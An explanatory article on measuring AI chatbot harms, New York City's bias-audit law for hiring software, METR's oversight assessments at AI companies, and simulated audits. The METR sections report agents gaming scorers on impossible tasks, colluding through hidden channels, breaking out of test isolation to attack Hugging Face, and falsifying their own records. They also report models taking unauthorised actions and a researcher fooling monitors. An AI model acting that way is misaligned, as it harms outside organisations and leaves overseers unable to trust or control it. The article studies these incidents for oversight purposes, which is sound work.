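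The company also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its own standards in these areas. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52 per cent. These figures do not contradict each other, because the baselines and conversations differed. A reader who wants to know how much safer the replies became has reason to prefer the clinicians' judgement. But the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if two people chose between yes and no at random.

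### What a log leaves out

A chat log records what someone typed, but not what they did next. A person who asks Claude for a break-up message may send it, rewrite it or decide not to send it. Sharma and colleagues looked for clues about what users did within the same conversation. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't come back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the researchers had tested the classifiers for this step on only a handful of real examples, so false positives could instead have made the figures too high.

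Logs also lack a comparison group. Some of OpenAI's 560,000 users would have had symptoms of psychosis or mania without ChatGPT, and the company can't tell from their conversations whether ChatGPT made those symptoms better or worse. Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty with feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. Potentially harmful conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been responsible, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, a larger share of the feedback may have come from personal conversations.

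The company also decides what to count. Severe reality distortion occurred in 1 in 1,300 conversations, or about 1 in 200 if moderate cases are included. Anthropic's definition leaves out most loss of skill, so someone who could no longer write a letter without Claude would usually not count. These choices are defensible, and Anthropic published its definitions and prompts so that others could use them. But outsiders can't apply them to the same conversations, and a company with worse results could choose not to publish its findings.

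### Surveys, outside researchers and staggered releases

With users' permission, a company could link logs to surveys. It could survey people whose conversations the classifier had flagged, and similar people whose conversations it had not, a month later about their relationships, health and decisions. This would show whether flagged conversations predict later problems, but not whether the chatbot caused them, and people in the worst state might be the least likely to reply. OpenAI and MIT took a step in this direction before the April update by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users alongside their four-week trial.

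Outside researchers with secure access to a sample of conversations could check the company's ratings and apply their own definitions. They should also examine conversations that the first filter discarded. In a separate check on conversations with user feedback, Anthropic's filter discarded about 12 per cent of those that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of its scales.

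A company could also measure an update's effects by releasing it to a random half of its users first and the other half later. OpenAI gave the April update to everyone within two days, which left it without a comparison group. If a new version raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, OpenAI would need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Few researchers could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

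The classifier would not need to be perfect, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups. The main complication is that people might tell a warmer, more flattering model about more of the symptoms they already had, which would look like an increase in illness. OpenAI could check for this by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of both groups.

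## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants. The law sets the calculation, the timetable and the place of publication, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to measure in their users' conversations and whether to publish it. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

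### Which tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends applicants for a job or employees for promotion. It covers only software that uses machine learning or a similar technique, in which a computer at least partly works out which facts about a person matter and how much. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define as the employer relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

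The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and a written test 30 per cent each. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. Applicants can't see the weights, and the employer decides whether its tool is covered.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

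### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors. The employer is responsible for getting the audit, even though the vendor built the software and often holds the data.

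The employer must then publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer need not offer one. A general notice on the careers page is enough. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the ten days start when the employer posts that notice, regardless of when it advertises the job. Someone who applies for a job advertised a month later may therefore get no warning period.

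A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting separately.

### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose 120 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 48 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so for women it is

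30% / 40% = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 does not settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

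Like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, Local Law 144 specifies what to measure but sets no passing score. The employer in the example could publish its 0.75 and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

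### Small groups

The ratio of 0.75 is also uncertain. With 120 men and 100 women, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.09, so a tool that treats men and women alike could easily have produced it. The uncertainty is greater in smaller groups. The table shows how the ratio changes if the software selects one more or one fewer woman, with the men's rate still at 40 per cent.

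| Women who applied | One fewer selected | 30% selected | One more selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A small group can distort everyone else's ratio too, if it has the highest rate. The city's rules include an example in which software scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, the same 75% rate as the 16 Hispanic men. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their scores.

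Comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate also makes fair tools look biased. If a tool gave 14 groups of 20 people the same 50 per cent chance, the best group's rate would typically reach about 69 per cent by luck, and the average ratio of a group's rate to the best group's would be roughly 0.73.

Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This threshold is a poor guide to reliability because it depends on the group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. The four Pacific Islander men in the city's example are 2.4 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor must include them. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people for a reliable estimate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous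 groups.

### Missing and artificial data

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83 per cent, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits, more applicants had incomplete information than complete.

Suppose the earlier example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 20 per cent and the ratio 0.50. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 53 per cent, well above the men's. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the most extreme case, where all the missing people belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the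 same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports used artificial test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this when real data are too scarce for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city has left auditors to define. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios calculated from those scores do not measure anything about the hiring software.

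Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer's software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each employer's ratio is 0.67, but both could publish the pooled ratio of 1.00.

### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

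The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is not covered. It may also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one. The 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

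The published audits are probably not typical. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Employers have a reason to withhold audits, since a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

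Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. Most of this difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The first study had about 30 ratios for each distinct report, so if the nine low ones had been scattered at random, about half of the reports would have contained at least one. Employers could therefore truthfully say that nearly all their ratios are above 0.8, even if half of their audits contain a lower one.

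The interviews also suggest why the audits are so thin. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the software and what evidence to collect. (Researchers have since run experiments on the resources a fairness audit needs.)

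### The comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one instance of potential non-compliance, while his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

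The comptroller's count of seventeen possible violations, against the city's one, is strong evidence that the city was not looking carefully. It is weaker evidence that the employers broke the law, because some may be able to show that their software falls outside it. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

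Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Those who did suspect something could have trouble reporting it. N'dure reports that when the comptroller made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's public hotline, 75 per cent of them went wrong. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts the hiring software audits that the law requires, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

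### What an impact ratio leaves out

With enough complete and relevant data, the audit can reveal that software selects some groups less often than others, but not whether it picks good employees. A lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 in a large group of applicants, even though it does nothing to identify good employees. An auditor would have to compare the scores with people's later job performance to check whether they predict it. Even then, the employer would have no results for the people it rejected, unless it hired some of them regardless of their scores.

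The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Software like that could still have a perfect ratio for sex and race. A test for disability would need a different method, since few applicants disclose a disability and different disabilities cause different problems. An auditor could, for example, ask people with speech impairments to take a video interview and see how the software scores them.

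The figures also exclude people who never applied. If an advertisement put off most qualified women, but the software selected female and male applicants at the same rate, the ratio would still be 1.00. The law does not cover software that searches for potential candidates or invites them to apply, though such software can determine who hears about a job.

The audit also does not have to show what recruiters did with a score. One recruiter may reject everyone below 70, while another reads every application and uses the score only to break ties. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring decision. To detect whether recruiters relied too heavily on the software, an auditor would need to know how often they overruled it, and whether they did so more readily for some groups than for others.

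### The case for the law

The law's defenders can reply that it was never meant to replace anti-discrimination laws. It makes employers produce figures that applicants, regulators and courts would otherwise struggle to get, using a formula that employment lawyers already know. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, think the law may do the most good by forcing employers to measure their results and consider whether they need the software at all. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

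That is a real effect, but it may not have helped applicants. The human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for decisions made without the software. If employers had to publish the same figures for both kinds of decisions, applicants and regulators could compare them.

There is also a case for having no passing score, because a strict minimum of 0.8 for every group would fail many fair tools, as the example of the 14 equal groups shows. Wright and colleagues would still prefer a minimum, even an arbitrary one. A minimum that applied only to groups large enough for a reliable estimate would avoid most of the false alarms.

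Letting employers decide in private whether the law applies is much harder to defend. Wright and colleagues would cover any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would put all audits on one public website. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much stronger evidence of a violation. They would also make a bad result harder to hide, though employers would still fear being sued over one.

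### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

The city has so far focused on enforcement rather than changing the law or its rule. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the 2021 law and a single rule, and mentioned no amendment. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

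WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher investigations, because the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises them to list the hiring tools they use. More staff will help the city find missing audits, but to prove a violation, investigators also need to know how much weight an employer gives the software. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could provide that information.

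Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban addresses the harm directly, whereas New York City's law requires only an audit. But without regular audits, an Illinois employer may not know that its software discriminates, and a rejected applicant may have no figures to prove it.

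Federal policy has moved the other way. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June argued against enforcing discrimination law on the basis of unequal outcomes, the kind of evidence an impact ratio provides. If federal agencies follow the memo, they will be less likely to act against an employer that publishes a low ratio. Private lawsuits could still put pressure on the software's vendors, which have no duties under Local Law 144. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the cases Mills describes, the court has to consider whether a vendor can itself face discrimination claims.

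## METR's assessments inside AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. It has no legal powers and depends on companies to give it access. In 2026 it assessed the internal models of four companies, investigated a security incident at OpenAI and reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risks from its models. METR takes no payment for such work, but companies give it free use of their models.

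### Four companies and their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally and how fast progress was.

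Most outside testing looks at a single model around the time of its release. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months, and an agent inside the company may have access to source code and computers that no customer can reach. Whether the agent could misuse that access depends partly on the company's monitoring, which covers many models and can change at any time. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these periodic assessments as much more promising than tests at release for judging the risks of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

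METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR published a single report in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

To get companies to take part, METR let them withdraw without the public knowing, until they approved the release of their information. A company could have withdrawn after a damning private report, leaving only the others in the public one. The results cover only companies that were willing to let METR publish, which may be the better-run ones. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR explicitly noted this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

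METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. Readers therefore can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring, although that finding would probably have put the most pressure on a company to improve. A commenter on METR's online summary argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

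### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It assessed the means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

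To assess motive, METR drew on cases of agents cheating in its own tests and on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how often models misbehave. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

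The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which a monitoring system can read, but the companies' monitoring varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, an advantage that a real model would not have. METR thinks the monitors would otherwise have caught the researcher almost immediately.

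METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This upper limit is the more informative finding, because "plausibly" leaves open how likely a small deployment was. The limit depends on somebody noticing a problem and starting an investigation. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the limit would soon need checking again.

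### The July incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. This was not quite a rogue deployment as METR defines it, because people at OpenAI had started the agents. But it shows how long a company can take to begin the investigation that METR assumes in its upper limit.

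OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They had seven agreed questions to answer. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

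The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

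The researchers call their answers preliminary. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and each researcher would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them during the visits. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own record. All the tampering the researchers saw was on a small scale, but the 7 per cent includes only what they detected.

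### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and nearly all the evidence came from a single week. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI's presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded both, along with OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did that week, but not whether OpenAI should have acted on earlier warning signs or why it took so long to notice.

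OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after receiving OpenAI's comments.

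OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two reports should not be read as confirming each other. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) said that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have access more like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the critics wanted a law requiring it after serious incidents.

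METR argues that the work "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI voluntarily let the researchers in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when asked. Harsher treatment might have discouraged other companies from inviting outside researchers. METR says this concern influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

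The investigation is a useful precedent for sharing evidence, since it gave the public a better explanation of why the agents acted as they did than it would otherwise have had. But the company under investigation set the limits, which makes it a poor model for holding companies to account. Companies and investigators could agree on the scope before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows which questions will be embarrassing, and could include the company's own mistakes as well as the models' behaviour. Before its work at OpenAI began, METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

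### When testing causes the harm

Four incidents at Anthropic also began during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations.

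The conditions that make a capability test informative, such as reduced safeguards and access to tools, can also make it dangerous. If the isolation fails, an unusually capable and poorly restrained model can reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

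Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better isolation would address only the first problem. The OpenAI case suggests also checking that the tasks can be solved, since impossible ones gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

Anthropic found three of its incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Gathering records for an outside review can therefore reveal a problem before the reviewer has read anything.

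Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would catch unknown ones. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16 (0.5⁴). Incidents in evaluations by other partners might also be harder to spot because they look different.

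### Reviewing Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. It had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they could use without being caught). Several others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm this could do. The rest include claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

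METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

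The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

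It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the evidence for it. But a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong together. Let *c* be the chance that the models are capable of causing one, *m* the chance that capable models would try, and *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

*c* × *m* × *s*.

If *c* is small enough, the risk is low whatever the other two numbers are. The table compares someone who finds Anthropic's evidence on alignment and safeguards convincing with someone who does not. The numbers are invented for illustration.

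| Reader and model | Capable (*c*) | Would try (*m*) | Safeguards fail (*s*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unconvinced, current model | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Convinced, much stronger model | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Unconvinced, much stronger model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

Both readers could call the current risk low. Once the models become much more capable, one reader still puts the risk below 1 per cent, while the other puts it at one in eight. The unconvinced reader's 50 per cent figures may reflect how little the available evidence rules out, rather than any evidence that the models are misaligned.

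METR's agreement was therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because it rested mainly on limits that each new model may remove. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger. Either would undermine the part of the argument METR found most convincing. To keep its rating at "low" for much stronger models, Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or safeguards.

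A company can also use a verdict like this to fix problems. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another part of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, explaining the differences.

### Deeper access from October

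Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access" to the company. The October reviewers had started earlier and did not have this access. METR published the first results from its deeper access on 5 November.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time from Anthropic's July models speeding up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to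 remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. The October review had no redactions, but it was based on much less evidence. A lack of redactions may therefore only mean that the company shared little sensitive information with the assessor.

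Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The October review is evidence that these ties do not prevent serious criticism, but it does not answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic could have blocked its publication.

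Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, argues that it is too early to call the role companies now want outsiders to play "auditing". Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor needs a claim that evidence could show to be false. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and no agreed test could prove that wrong, however much access METR had to the company.

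## How much access and independence an auditor needs

METR relied on a single document for its October review of Anthropic's risk report and had employee-like access for the November one. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped. Measuring that would require repeating the same audit many times with different amounts of access, which is hardly practical at a real company. Goyal and colleagues did this with simulated audits and published the results in November 2026.

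### Three simulated audits

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor and trained it on examples with known answers. They varied three resources: access, data and computing power. Access was how far into the model the probe could reach, from the answer alone to the hidden layers nearest the input. Data was the number of queries, and computing power was the size of the probe. They trained a probe 64 times for each combination of resources and tested it on cases left out of its training.

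In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If hiring software recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the gap is 0.10. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data and made some fairer than others. The probe could make 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. Its score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

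Another task tested whether the probe could detect a company that manipulates its answers. In a hiring audit, for example, the auditor would ask about one applicant, and the company would return the model's response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite result. The task used 1,500 small classifiers. The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

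The last task was to detect lies by four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe was trained on between 100 and 3,000 conversations and again scored by AUROC.

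| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in error) | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated answers (rise in AUROC) | Helped up to about 100 queries | Rarely helped | About 0.19 in total |
| Lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one |

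The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor sends *n* random queries, half from each group, and the model says yes to about half of each. The standard error of the estimated gap is then

√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*.

The auditor's sampling error is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100, and 0.01 with 10,000. Seeing inside the model does little to reduce it.

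For manipulated answers, a probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made, because a "no" taken from another applicant looks the same as a real one. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains more detail about which applicant the model actually processed. With full access, the average was still only about 0.69, though that includes probes with very few queries.

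### When more data can replace access

A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's internals could offer more queries instead. The auditor loses very little from this in a fairness audit. But the extra queries don't help at all in catching manipulated answers if the auditor sees only yes or no.

Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. How well data could substitute for access also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that worked for Gemma might therefore give Mistral's auditors too little access.

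The fairness result also assumes that the outputs are genuine. An auditor who trusts the company can estimate a fairness gap from outputs alone, but one who suspects cheating first needs enough access to check them.

### What the simulations leave out

The small classifiers had only five inputs, and the fairness probe learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew. An auditor of real hiring software has nothing like that to learn from. The paper's main charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which an auditor couldn't pick without knowing the right answers.

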